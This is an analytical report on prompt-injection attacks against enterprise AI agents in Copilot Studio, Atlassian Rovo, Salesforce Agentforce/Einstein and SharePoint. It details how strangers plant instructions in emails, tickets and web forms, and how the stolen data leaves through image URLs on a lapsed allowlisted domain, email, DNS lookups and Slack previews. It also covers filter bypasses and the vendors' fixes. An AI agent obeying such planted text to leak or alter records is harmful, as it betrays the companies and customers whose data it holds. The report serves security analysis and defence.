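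The attack took several emails. In the first, the attacker told the agent to reply with the names of the files it consulted, and the agent did. In the second, the attacker asked for the names of its tools. The agent listed the two that Zenity had connected and an internal search tool that Copilot Studio uses. With these names, the attacker could write much more precise instructions. In the next email, the attacker asked for everything in the customer file, and Zenity Labs received all of it, about ten rows. Zenity estimates that one reply could carry about a hundred. In a further email, the attacker told the agent to fetch customer records from Salesforce and send them to the attacker's address, and dozens of complete records arrived.

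An incoming email triggered the attack, which reached the records through the agent's Salesforce tool and sent them out through the agent's own email. It took only as many records as would fit into one message, so Zenity overstates the result in describing it as the theft of the "entire CRM". An attacker could presumably have asked for the rest in later messages, though each would have given the company another chance to notice.

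Unlike the attacker in the JSM demonstration, this one got replies within seconds, and they contained the information needed for the next attempt. A stranger who knew only the support address could learn how the agent worked by asking it. No employee saw the exchange as it happened. Microsoft keeps records of agents' interactions, but Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), an independent commentary, compares searching them for a single theft to looking for a needle in a haystack.

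This agent had much more power than its task required. It had to read messages from strangers and look up customers, but it only needed to forward requests to colleagues. If it could have sent email only to the company's own addresses, it could still have done its work, and the attacker couldn't have used it to email data out of the company. Zenity's main recommendation is to specify exactly which senders can trigger an agent. That suits a mailbox for employees or a few known partners, but a customer mailbox has to accept messages from people the company can't list in advance.

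Zenity reported the flaw to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 13 March and issued a fix on 24 April. The next day, Zenity found that its emails no longer worked. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and paid Zenity $8,000. Office 365 IT Pros admitted to being instinctively suspicious of researchers' announcements, but took this one seriously because Microsoft had.

Microsoft did not explain what it had changed. Zenity concluded from its own tests that Microsoft had mainly added a classifier that recognises malicious instructions and keeps them from reaching the agent. If so, anyone could still email the mailbox, and the agent could still read Salesforce and write to any address. Zenity therefore maintains that the attack is still possible with different wording. Its article includes no new email that got past the classifier, so this is a prediction, but a plausible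 one given how easily Simakov reworded her tickets for Cursor. Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, told Mitchell that such hijacking "is not a vulnerability you can fix" and that companies would have to manage it.

At Black Hat, Zenity's Tamir Ishay Sharbat said that developers often filter what goes into the model and what comes out to the user, but that there was "no filter between the LLM and its tools". An email that passes the first filter can make the agent search Salesforce without a further check. Microsoft has since come closer to this view. In January 2026, Microsoft (2026) described crafted input as a primary way to steer Copilot Studio agents into unsafe actions, and said that such input could arrive through automatic triggers as well as users' prompts. It likened an agent's tools to the ability to run code and promoted real-time protection for these agents in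 Defender, its security product.

### Whether a ticket could turn Rovo against its user

Atlassian also has its own assistant, Rovo, which searches Jira, Confluence and other connected services and can carry out tasks in them. On 5 August 2026 the security firm PromptArmor published *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, which describes how planted instructions can make Rovo send a company's data to an outsider.

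In the demonstration, a user uploaded a document that appeared to be a guide to managing a backlog of work but contained hidden instructions, and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searched Jira and Confluence, as it would have done anyway, then added what it found to the end of the attacker's web address and opened that address. The attacker could then read the tickets and documents in his website's logs, and did. Rovo did not ask the user for approval before opening the address, and a user who returned to the chat later saw only sensible suggestions about the tickets.

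The attack worked even when an administrator had turned off Rovo's web search for the whole company. PromptArmor found that this setting stopped Rovo from searching the web but left it a separate tool for opening web pages. That tool did not check whether Rovo had composed an address itself. PromptArmor adds that Rovo displays images from addresses in its own output, which could provide a second way to send data out, but it did not demonstrate a complete attack using images.

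PromptArmor also calls the attack zero-click. The Hacker News (2026) disputes this because the victim has to give Rovo the document and make a request. It accepts the narrower claim that sending the data requires no separate approval.

PromptArmor did not test whether an outside customer's ticket could carry the instructions instead of the uploaded document, but it says the attack does not depend on their source and lists support tickets as another example. A customer's JSM request appears in Jira as a work item, and Rovo searches Jira to answer ordinary questions, so the ticket's text could reach Rovo. The Cato demonstration had also shown a ticket steering a different model that worked with Atlassian's data.

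An attack through a ticket is probably possible, but PromptArmor has not demonstrated one, and it would face obstacles that the document attack did not. The user gave Rovo the document along with the request, whereas Rovo would have to pick the attacker's ticket out of its search results. It might then read only part of the ticket, or screen tickets differently from uploaded files. The victim would also need access to the helpdesk's tickets, because Rovo can access only what its user can.

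It is unclear whether Atlassian has fixed the flaw. PromptArmor reported it on 23 May 2026 and received a case number two days later. It wrote again on 4 June and 29 July, heard nothing more, and published its findings, stating that Rovo was still vulnerable. The Hacker News checked on 8 August and could not confirm a fix, and no public confirmation seems to have appeared since. Atlassian may have changed the tool without announcing it.

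Atlassian fixed a separate Rovo flaw on its own servers on 8 July 2026. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes a link that opened Rovo with the attacker's instructions already filled in, so one click by a logged-in employee was enough to start the theft. An attacker could have put such a link in a support ticket, but an employee would have had to click it, and the agent's instructions would have come from the link, not from the ticket's text. PromptArmor still described Rovo as vulnerable four weeks after Atlassian's fix.

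Until Atlassian confirms that it has closed the other route, a company can limit which employees and products use Rovo, which is on by default in Atlassian's paid Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans. The Hacker News notes that on a site with several Jira products, Rovo's chat and search stay available if Rovo is blocked for one product but still enabled for another. If an administrator switches it off only for the helpdesk, staff might still be able to use it.

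## ForcedLeak: a sales enquiry form and an expired domain

A sales enquiry form is meant for people the company has never dealt with, whereas most helpdesk tickets come from existing customers. On 25 September 2025, Noma Security, an Israeli startup that sells protection for AI agents, disclosed an attack it named ForcedLeak. The attack began with a sales enquiry form and ended with sales leads' email addresses in the logs of a server that Noma's researchers controlled. It worked against Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents, when a company also used Web-to-Lead. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) is a repost of Noma's full account on an online forum. For its test, Noma turned on Web-to-Lead and submitted an enquiry under an invented name. Its account mentions no company that lost data this way.

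### A field with room for instructions

Noma looked for a field in the Web-to-Lead form that could hold its instructions. The first name and company fields hold 40 characters each, and the last name and email address fields hold 80 each. Noma judged these too limited for an attack and chose the Description field, where visitors can explain what they want. That field holds 42,000 characters, or roughly 7,000 words, and anyone who could open the web page could fill it in.

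The field accepted far more text than the attack needed. Noma's planted text is only about 400 characters long, so a limit of 1,000 characters, which is enough for most sales enquiries, would not have blocked it. A limit of 255, like the one on the subject lines that Zenity Labs found Einstein reading, would have blocked Noma's wording but perhaps not a shorter version. Noma does not report trying to fit the instructions into a short field or split them across several. A company can leave the Description field off its form, but its sales staff would then lose visitors' own descriptions of what they want to buy.

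Before comparing the fields, Noma asked the agent what colour red and yellow make when mixed, and the agent answered correctly. Noma took this as a sign that the agent would go beyond its sales role and that an attacker could exploit this lack of boundaries.

The answer shows that the agent accepted tasks unrelated to Salesforce's data. But the damaging part of the later attack was a request for leads' email addresses, an ordinary subject for a sales agent, so an agent that refused questions about colours might still have answered it. A stricter limit would have helped only if it restricted which records the agent could look up for a given enquiry or what it could put in a reply. Noma repeated the colour question in the planted text, probably because a correct answer would show at once that the agent was acting on that text.

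### From an employee's question to an image

The planted text had no effect until an employee asked about the lead. Noma also wrote the employee's side, and in the final version the employee asked the agent to look up the lead by name, answer the lead's questions, and then draft an email to the lead with the results. Martin (2025), in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*, quotes Noma's view that "predictable employee queries" were one of the weaknesses behind the attack.

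This request made the attacker's job easier because the employee had told the agent to answer questions, and the planted text was a numbered list made up mostly of questions. The agent could therefore follow the planted text while doing what the employee had asked. If the employee had asked only for a one-line summary of the enquiry, the agent might have produced one and stopped. A busy salesperson might well make the same request, but Noma calls the request "optimized", which implies that there were earlier versions, and does not describe how those turned out. Noma also does not say how many versions of the planted text the researchers tried or which language model the agent used.

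The first two items on the list were a question about the number of leads in the system and the colour question. The third was a request for the leads' email addresses. The fourth was an instruction to end the reply with an image whose web address contained the answer to the third. The agent searched the CRM, found the other leads' email addresses, and wrote a reply that included the image.

To display an image, a browser sends a request to the server named in the image's address. The request includes the rest of the address, which the server can log. Noma had set up a server to do this, so the email addresses reached its logs when the employee's browser tried to load the image. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* explains that the data was in the image's address. The Hacker News (2025) describes the data as leaving "in the form of a PNG image",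 but the picture itself was irrelevant.

Willison, in *ForcedLeak*, calls this a classic case of the lethal trifecta, with an image used to send the data out. The attack did not require the agent to have permission to send email or the employee to click anything. Reviewing every draft could have protected the pump company, but it would not have helped here, because the browser sent the data while the email was still a draft. The employee may have seen the other leads' addresses on the screen, because the planted text included an instruction to give them as an ordinary answer, but by then the browser had already sent the request.

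Noma demonstrated only the theft of email addresses. It says other data was also at risk, including sales forecasts, internal messages and records of past dealings with customers, and that attackers could alter CRM records. The wider theft is plausible because an agent that can search leads can often search other records. Altering records would require different tools, which Noma did not show the agent using.

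The amount of data is also limited because it has to fit into a URL. By default, many web servers reject URLs longer than about 8,000 characters, which is enough for around 300 email addresses of 25 characters each. An attacker could raise the limit on his own server, but the agent would still have to write out the whole list correctly.

### The rule that should have blocked the image

Browsers can already stop this kind of leak by enforcing a *content security policy* (CSP), a set of rules that a website sends with a page to restrict where the browser may load content from. A CSP has a separate rule, or directive, for each kind of content, such as images, fonts or scripts. Before requesting an image, the browser checks whether the image's domain is listed in the image directive. If it isn't, the browser doesn't make the request, so any data in the image's address isn't sent.

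Salesforce's *Manage Trusted URLs*, a help page for administrators, describes the policy as protection against cross-site scripting and similar attacks. The policy also applies to prompt injection, because the agent's reply appears inside a Salesforce page and the browser checks its images like any others. If Noma had used an image on a domain that was not on the trusted list, the browser would have refused to load it.

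The researchers therefore searched the more than 20 domains listed in Salesforce's image directive for one they could control. They found one whose name suggested a Salesforce content service. Its entry had a wildcard, so it covered every address under that domain. Salesforce had let the registration lapse, which meant anyone could register the name, and Noma bought it for about $5.

The browser then allowed the image request, as the policy specified. A CSP lists domain names but not their owners, so the browser could not detect that this domain had changed owners. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* adds that the trusted domain gave the attack a good chance of escaping detection. Anyone checking the company's network records would have seen a request for an image from what looked like a Salesforce address.

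Salesforce's customers had little chance of preventing this. Administrators can add domains to the policy, but Salesforce says it also adds its own addresses to each directive, and that these do not appear in the customer's list of trusted URLs. Reviewing that list would therefore not have revealed the lapsed domain. An administrator could have found the domain by inspecting the policy as the browser received it, as Noma did, but would also have had to check who owned each domain to learn that it had lapsed. Noma does not say how long the domain had been available for an attacker to buy.

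### Whether the attack needed the expired domain

Noma writes that without a way round the CSP, getting the data out "would have been impossible". This is true of getting data out through an image on a domain outside the allowlist, but it is probably too strong for the whole attack.

The image directive that Noma published also allowed any address under Amazon's main cloud services domain, and addresses belonging to Cloudinary, an image-hosting company. The public can open accounts with both. An attacker might have been able to host an image with one of them and read the leaked data in its access records, without an expired domain. Noma does not report testing this, and it would work only if the service showed customers the full addresses that browsers requested.

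EchoLeak, an earlier attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, got data out through a domain that Microsoft still controlled. Itay Ravia, the head of Aim Labs, the security research group that found EchoLeak, told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of it aimed at Salesforce. In EchoLeak, an outsider's email made Copilot put internal data into an image's address, and a Microsoft Teams service on Copilot's allowlist forwarded the request to the attacker, according to *EchoLeak* (2025). Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known use of it against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

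Ravia's comparison is fair, although he has an interest in presenting his group's discovery as the original. In both cases, an outsider's message reached an assistant with access to internal data, and the data left the system in the address of an image that the CSP permitted. The main difference is how the allowlist failed. Salesforce's contained a domain that the company no longer owned, while Microsoft's contained a working service that would fetch addresses on request. Renewing every domain would therefore prevent ForcedLeak's exact method but not EchoLeak's. Ravia expected more such flaws in agents that retrieve stored text and pass it to a model.

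The attacker also had slower ways to get the data out. The agent could have shown the employee a link with the data in its address, because an image directive does not stop anyone from clicking a link. The employee in Noma's test had also asked for an email to the lead, who was the attacker. If the agent had put the other leads' addresses in the draft and the employee had sent it without reading it closely, the data would have left by ordinary email. Both routes depend on a mistake by the employee, whereas the attack through the expired domain could succeed without one.

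### From the report to the fix

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce acknowledged the report on 31 July but gave no date for a fix, which Noma says is the company's usual practice. On 8 September, Salesforce began to enforce its Trusted URLs control on the output of Agentforce and its Einstein AI features. According to Hackread, it had also regained the lapsed domain by then. Noma, which had bought the domain, does not explain how Salesforce got it back. Noma published its account on 25 September.

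Salesforce had made other changes against prompt injection in the meantime. Its *Security Advisories* for 14 and 25 August announce that a person would have to confirm certain standard actions before an agent carried them out. These include updating a customer's contact details, adding a comment to a case and resetting a password. Salesforce did not connect these changes with Noma's report. They would help against the tampering with contact details that Zenity Labs had demonstrated, but would not have stopped ForcedLeak, because the agent in that attack only searched for records and wrote a reply.

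News reports gave ForcedLeak a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale companies use to help decide which flaws to fix first. Dataconomy (2025) attributes the score to Noma, and Hackread reports that it started at 9.1. The company that finds a flaw benefits from a high score, but even parties without that interest can disagree. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* records that Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The scale rates how serious an attack would be and what an attacker would need to carry it out, but not how often an agent would obey the planted text.

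### What Trusted URLs changed

Administrators already used the Trusted URLs page to add domains to the content security policy. In September 2025, Salesforce extended it to agents' output. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that an administrator must now approve any external address that an agent generates or calls, either in the Trusted URLs list or in that agent's instructions. Salesforce's own standard addresses are allowed by default.

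PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* describes how this works in Agentforce's chat window. Before the reply appears, Salesforce replaces each unapproved web address with a placeholder, so the browser has no address to load and the employee has no link to click. This control is broader than the CSP's image directive, which would have left a link intact. Salesforce has since added the same protection to a newer product, Agentforce Coworker, which removes addresses by default, according to Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*.

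The control makes work for administrators because an agent's links to outside sites, such as a feedback form or a supplier's documentation, stop working until someone adds their domains. TechNadu notes that each added domain counts as trusted throughout the company's Salesforce account, not only in what agents write. PromptArmor recommends avoiding wildcards that cover sites where anyone can post content, and allowing images only from domains that need to supply them.

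An allowlist also has to be kept up to date. If a company approves a supplier's domain and the supplier later lets it lapse, an attacker could buy it, as Noma bought Salesforce's. The control does not block every way of sending data out, either. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a 2026 attack called SalesBleed, which also began with a Web-to-Lead form, got past the control until Salesforce fixed the bypass on 18 August that year.

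Noma had named four weaknesses, and each supplied a different part of the attack. Salesforce's announced fix dealt with one of them.

| Part of the attack | Weakness that Noma identified | Announced fix |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Too little checking of text from the form | None |
| Trigger | Employees' predictable questions about leads | None |
| Reach into private data | Too few limits on what the agent would answer | None |
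| Way out | An allowlist that included a lapsed domain | Domain regained; agents' web addresses restricted |

In its notice to customers, quoted by The Hacker News, Salesforce described Trusted URLs as an additional layer of defence that keeps data from escaping "after a successful prompt injection". It told reporters that the patches stop agents' output from going to untrusted addresses, and called prompt injection "a complex and evolving area". Salesforce did not promise in either statement that an agent would ignore instructions in a lead.

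So a stranger could still submit instructions through the form after 8 September, and an agent could still follow them. It might search for other leads and list them in its reply, where only the employee would see them, or include them in a draft email for the employee to send. An agent with permission to send email could send the leads out itself, without needing a web address. PromptArmor similarly says that agents' tools require other defences, such as human approval.

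The fix also did not delete any text that attackers had already put in customers' databases. Noma advised companies to search their existing leads for unusual instructions, since an enquiry can sit in the CRM for months before an employee asks an agent about it.

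## Other attacks through Salesforce and SharePoint forms

Salesforce's restrictions on web addresses can stop only attacks that need a web address. An attacker doesn't need one to make an agent damage records inside the CRM or send email. Security companies demonstrated both kinds of attack, and in September 2026 one of them also got web addresses past the restrictions. Like ForcedLeak, all these attacks began with text that a stranger could submit through a form.

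### A planted case that waits for a second question

Zenity presented an attack called Prompt Mines at the Black Hat conference in August 2025, a month before Noma disclosed ForcedLeak. It targeted Salesforce's Einstein assistant and was meant to corrupt customers' contact details, not steal them.

Einstein's design should have made this difficult. Most agents read a tool's results immediately. When an employee asked Einstein for a list of open cases, the model chose the search tool, but ordinary software displayed the results without first passing them to the model. If a stranger had put instructions in a case's subject line, the employee would see them as text, and no model would act on them. Zenity Labs regards this design as a deliberate sacrifice of usefulness for security.

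The protection lasted only until the employee's next question, when the model read the stranger's text. Einstein kept the search results in its context so that it could answer follow-up questions, which people often ask after seeing a list. Salesforce could have discarded the results after displaying them, but an assistant has to read a customer's case at some point to discuss it.

Zenity first checked this with harmless tests. It put a false name for the employee in a case's subject line, asked Einstein for the open cases, and then asked for the employee's name. Einstein gave the false one. Zenity then planted a case that named two invented customer accounts. Einstein would normally search the CRM when asked which accounts were available, but this time it named the invented accounts without searching. The employee would have seen nothing odd in the list of cases, because Einstein displayed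 only the first three. The planted case was further down, but the model had the whole list in its context.

Zenity's instructions for changing contact details were too long for a 255-character subject line, so it split them across four cases, which gave it up to 1,020 characters. That is more than twice the length of the text in ForcedLeak. A character limit on a form field therefore offers less protection than it seems to if one person can submit the form repeatedly. The limit still makes the attack harder, because the employee's search has to return all four cases together and staff have four strange subject lines to notice instead of one.

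An employee triggered the attack with two ordinary questions, asking for the open cases and then what the first one was about. Einstein looked up the customers' contact records and overwrote them one after another, giving each the same email address. According to Zenity, the employee could not stop it after asking the second question. Zenity adds that planted text could take effect even five turns after entering the conversation, so an employee might not connect the damage with the list of cases.

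Einstein could not change records by default, so the attack depended on an administrator having added a write action, in this case Salesforce's standard one for updating a customer's contact details. Zenity thinks companies are likely to add such actions because they are useful and easy to set up, but it gives no figures. Without a write action, the planted text could only have produced false answers, as it did in the earlier tests.

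No data left the company in Zenity's test. But an attacker who replaced customers' email addresses with his own might receive messages meant for those customers, such as quotations or password resets. Zenity did not try this. If it worked, a control on the agent's output would not stop it, because the data would leave in the company's normal correspondence.

It is unclear when Prompt Mines stopped working. When Zenity reported it, Salesforce replied that its engineers already knew of the problem and that it did not give dates for fixes. Zenity wrote that the attack still worked. However, The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports that Salesforce told SecurityWeek it had fixed the flaw on 11 July 2025, before the conference. Both statements could be true if Zenity wrote its account before that date, or if Salesforce blocked only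 one version of the attack. Either way, the confirmation step that Salesforce announced in August 2025 for updates to contact details should help, because an employee who has only asked what a case is about has no reason to approve an update.

### Stolen records sent by email

On 15 April 2026, Capsule Security, another security company, published two attacks in which agents emailed stolen data to an outsider. One used Salesforce's Agentforce and the other used Microsoft's Copilot Studio. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes both.

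The Salesforce attack, PipeLeak, closely resembles the invented attack on the pump company. A stranger put instructions in a public sales enquiry form, and an employee later asked an Agentforce agent to review the lead. The agent followed the instructions, retrieved lead records from the CRM and emailed them out. Capsule got the agent to retrieve many leads at once, so a single enquiry could expose much more than the record it created. An email can also carry far more data than the image URL in ForcedLeak, which fits only a few hundred addresses.

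Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection but told Capsule that the route for sending data out was "configuration-specific", because customers could require a person to approve the agent's actions. Capsule objected that requiring approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. Its more persuasive objection was that the default settings were insecure. Salesforce was right that the attack needed an agent that could email outsiders without approval, but a company could have created one by connecting an email action and keeping the default settings.

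Salesforce then said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and now required confirmation by default for agents' email actions, according to Claw Times, a news aggregator citing VentureBeat. None of the eight standard actions in Salesforce's advisory of 25 August 2025 sends email, and the company had only recommended confirmation before anything sensitive in actions that customers built themselves.

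ShareLeak, the Microsoft attack, began with a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing files and lists within an organisation. The attacker typed instructions into a field such as the comments box. Copilot Studio added the entry to the agent's standing instructions, and the agent treated the attacker's text as though the company had written it. The agent then read customers' names, addresses and telephone numbers from SharePoint lists and emailed them out.

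No employee seems to have been involved. CSO Online describes the text as passing straight from the form to the agent, which is how Copilot Studio's automatic triggers work. According to Microsoft's severity rating, reproduced in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), an attacker needed no account and no action by a user. This makes ShareLeak more automatic than PipeLeak, in which the attacker had to wait for somebody to ask about the lead. But many SharePoint forms are open only to employees, so outsiders can attack this way only if the company has given them access to the form, whereas a sales enquiry form is public from the start.

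Capsule blames both attacks on the agents' inability to reliably separate instructions from data, but agents that refuse planted instructions have the same weakness. The planted text in ShareLeak imitated instructions from the system's operator, which may have helped the attack succeed. CSO Online does not report which models the agents used or how many submissions Capsule tried.

### Whether Microsoft's patch held

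According to Claw Times, Capsule reported ShareLeak to Microsoft on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. Microsoft also gave it a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of security flaws. The catalogue entry, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), appeared a week after the patch.

Claw Times reports that the patch did not fully prevent data from leaving. If true, this is important because Microsoft told customers that they did not need to do anything. But CSO Online reports that data left even when Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged suspicious behaviour, and does not say that this happened after the patch. The failure to block attacks that had been detected could well have been part of the original flaw, and a reader could easily mistake it for a failure of the patch.

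Claw Times also misstates the patch's age, calling it four months old in a mid-April article, though by its own account Microsoft had issued it three months earlier. Claw Times could still be right that the attack works despite the patch, since a patch that blocks one wording may miss another. Confirming this would require Capsule to have repeated the attack after 15 January and recorded what data arrived, but neither Claw Times nor CSO Online describes such a test. The available evidence shows only that Microsoft's warnings did not stop the theft when Capsule first demonstrated it.

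After Capsule reported the attacks, Microsoft treated ShareLeak as a flaw in its product, with a CVE number and a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Salesforce at first attributed the route by which data left in PipeLeak to how customers had set up their agents. CSO Online reports that PipeLeak did not qualify for a CVE number, although Capsule considered it critical.

A CVE number is useful even when a vendor repairs the flaw on its own servers, because companies learn that a problem existed and roughly when, and can check their records. According to the description in Microsoft's entry, which Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) reproduces, an outsider could view sensitive information over a network. The description does not mention forms or prompt injection, so an administrator could not tell from it which agents to examine. Salesforce assigned no CVE number to PipeLeak, but it did explain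 what it had changed. Its customers therefore know that an agent must now ask before sending email, and they can check whether somebody has turned that setting off.

Severity scores are a poor guide to how ShareLeak compares with other attacks. Microsoft's 7.5 for ShareLeak reflects an easy attack that exposes a lot of data but doesn't alter any. Noma gave ForcedLeak 9.4, although that attack needed an employee to ask a question and yielded only email addresses in the demonstration.

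Security databases also list an automated estimate of the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Tenable listed about 0.1% for ShareLeak and STAR Labs listed about 1.4%. The figures probably differ because they were recorded on different dates. These estimates help companies decide which software to update first, but customers had nothing to update for ShareLeak.

### SalesBleed and the Trusted URLs control

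On 24 September 2026, about a year after Noma published ForcedLeak, Zenity disclosed SalesBleed, another attack on Agentforce that began with Web-to-Lead and combined several flaws. According to the Russian news report *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026), a stranger submits a lead with hidden instructions, an employee later asks Agentforce to process it, and the agent searches for other records that the employee has permission to see. Poireault describes the attack as needing no interaction from the victim, which leaves out the employee's request.

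*Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026), a Japanese report, says that the agent in Zenity's test could read Accounts as well as the list of leads. Accounts are the records of companies that a business already deals with. Zenity extracted company names, deal sizes and email addresses. A list of current customers with the value of each deal would be more useful to a competitor than the enquirers' email addresses that ForcedLeak yielded. Poireault quotes Zenity as saying the agent's search tool could also have reached contacts and other records, though Zenity demonstrated only the theft of the data it asked for.

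Zenity then had to get the data past Trusted URLs. To remove unapproved addresses, that control has to recognise any text that a browser would treat as an address. Antipov reports that it mishandled some domain endings and some sequences of special characters, so an address written in one of these ways stayed in the reply and still worked in the browser. In ForcedLeak the fault was in the allowlist itself, whereas here the control never checked Zenity's unlisted domain against the allowlist because it did not recognise it as a domain.

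Poireault reports that the data left through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to find the server for a web address. Before a browser can load an image, it must look up the domain, and the lookup normally ends at a server chosen by the domain's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive data that an agent has written into the domain name, even if the browser never loads the image. A full domain name has at most about 250 characters, far fewer than a URL can have. One lookup could carry a few company names and deal sizes, but stealing a whole customer list would take many lookups.

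Antipov instead describes a complete image request reaching the attacker's server, which could carry more data than a lookup. He and Poireault may be describing different stages of the same event, since the lookup comes before the request. Neither explains why the content security policy did not block an image from an unlisted domain. One possible reason is that browsers sometimes look up the domains on a page in advance to save time, and a content security policy does not reliably prevent this. That would fit Antipov's report that Agentforce could tell the employee that security rules had blocked some content after the data had already left. An employee who saw this message would probably think the protection had worked and not report anything.

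Zenity found another way to send stolen data out of a company, through Slack, which Salesforce owns. When somebody posts a link in Slack, the program fetches the linked page to display a preview. If an agent posted a link to an attacker's server with stolen data in the address, Slack would send that data to the server without anyone opening the link. A company might overlook this risk because only colleagues can read the messages in its own Slack.

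Zenity used the third flaw to post phishing messages in Slack rather than to steal data. These messages try to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Agentforce's standard action for replying in Slack threads could post without asking the employee or showing who had started the action. Waizel and colleagues had imagined a similar phishing attack in Jira. In SalesBleed, the message came from the company's own agent in an existing conversation, so a colleague would have had less reason to suspect it than an email from outside. The colleague still had to act on the message for the attack to do harm.

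Zenity reported the flaws on 1 June 2026. Salesforce fixed the Trusted URLs bypass on 18 August, according to Poireault, and Zenity confirmed this the next day. This fix stopped only the data theft, although Poireault writes that it remedied the issues. By 20 August, Slack messages showed who had started the action. On 21 September, Zenity confirmed the last change, which closed the phishing route by making the agent ask the user before it posts. Zenity published its findings three days later. 三村 reports that SalesBleed has no CVE number and that public sources show no real attack using it.

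Antipov notes that the planted lead stayed in the CRM, so every new request about it gave the instructions another chance to work. Limiting the number of submissions would not prevent these further attempts, because the attacker would not have to submit anything more.

### What the fixes closed

The table compares Capsule's and Zenity's attacks with ForcedLeak and the Jira demonstration. The dates are those of publication.

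| Attack | Way in | Trigger | Reach | Way out or damage | What the fix closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jira demonstration (June 2025) | Helpdesk ticket | Engineer handles the ticket with an AI model | Helpdesk data open to the engineer | Data written into the ticket | No fix reported |
| Prompt Mines (August 2025) | Support cases from a form or email | Employee asks a follow-up question about a list of cases | Customers' contact records | Contact details overwritten | Fixed, according to Salesforce; contact updates now need confirmation |
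| ForcedLeak (September 2025) | Sales enquiry form | Employee asks about the lead | Other leads' email addresses | Image on a lapsed domain | Way out: domain regained, web addresses restricted |
| PipeLeak (April 2026) | Sales enquiry form | Employee asks the agent to review the lead | Lead records in bulk | Email | Way out: email actions need confirmation by default |
| ShareLeak (April 2026) | SharePoint form | Apparently the submission itself | Customer data in SharePoint lists | Email | Patched in January 2026; method not disclosed |
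| SalesBleed (September 2026) | Sales enquiry form | Employee asks about the lead | Leads and customer accounts | Web addresses and Slack previews; phishing in Slack | Way out: bypass closed; Slack posts need confirmation |

Salesforce's known fixes all restrict what an agent can do after it has followed the planted text. For the three thefts, the company restricted how data could leave, and for the altered contact details and the Slack messages, it required an employee to confirm the action. It did not announce for any of these attacks that agents would now ignore instructions in a lead or a case. The forms still accept the same text from strangers because customers could not use them otherwise.

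The claim that vendors block data from leaving but still let injected instructions reach the agent is well supported for Salesforce, but it's a guess for Microsoft. Microsoft did not disclose how it fixed ShareLeak. Its earlier fix for the customer-service mailbox agent seems to have been a classifier on the agent's input, judging by Zenity's account, which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, also published. Either company may also have moved its agents to a model that better resists injected instructions, without announcing it as a fix.

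Restricting how data can leave an agent is a sensible first defence, because software can check whether an employee has approved an email however the attacker words the planted text. But an agent can have many ways to send data out, and each restriction at Salesforce left others open. Within a year, researchers used a sales enquiry form to get data out through an expired domain, then by email, and then through addresses that the filter did not recognise.

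The restrictions still made attacks harder. ForcedLeak required a domain that cost about $5, while SalesBleed required someone to find mistakes in the software that checks addresses, which takes more skill. A company can also reduce the number of ways data can leave by giving the agent fewer tools, although connecting a popular product such as Slack may add routes that the company did not consider, like the link preview.

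Researchers have also found repeated attacks on platforms other than Salesforce. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, which EchoLeak had targeted a year earlier. These attacks arrived by email. Zenity presents Prompt Mines and ForcedLeak as the same techniques reappearing on different platforms. That fairly describes how the instructions got in and stayed there until an employee used the agent, but it is less accurate about what followed. Prompt Mines needed permission to change records but did not need to send data out, while ForcedLeak needed a way to send data out but only needed permission to read records. A company fully protected against one could therefore have remained exposed to the other.

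### The limits of a vendor's demonstration

Zenity, Noma, Capsule and Cato have a commercial interest in these attacks, but the responses from Microsoft and Salesforce give their demonstrations some independent support. Microsoft probably wouldn't have created a public record of ShareLeak if its engineers had found nothing wrong, and Salesforce changed its product after PipeLeak and SalesBleed. Both companies, however, gain if customers believe a flaw is fixed, so a fix that only the vendor has checked deserves as much caution as a danger that only its discoverer has described.

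The discoverers' own interests affect how they label their findings more than the facts they report. For instance, giving each discovery a memorable name can make one weakness look like many. ForcedLeak, PipeLeak and SalesBleed all rely on an agent following instructions in a sales enquiry, but someone counting named attacks would count three separate dangers.

A more serious limit is that the researchers chose or built the systems they attacked. Einstein could corrupt contact details only because Zenity had assumed that a company would add an action for changing them. The agents in Capsule's tests could email outsiders, and the agent in SalesBleed could read customers' accounts as well as leads. These settings are all plausible, and some were defaults. But readers cannot tell from the demonstrations how many companies use them together, and therefore whether an attack would have worked at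 most of Salesforce's customers or at very few.

Researchers who build their own test system also know which tools the agent has and what the employee will ask, and they can see the agent's reply and try again after each failure. A stranger filling in a real company's form usually has none of these advantages. But a criminal can spend longer on a valuable target than a researcher spends on a demonstration, and can send the same text to thousands of companies in the hope that a few have settings that let the attack work.

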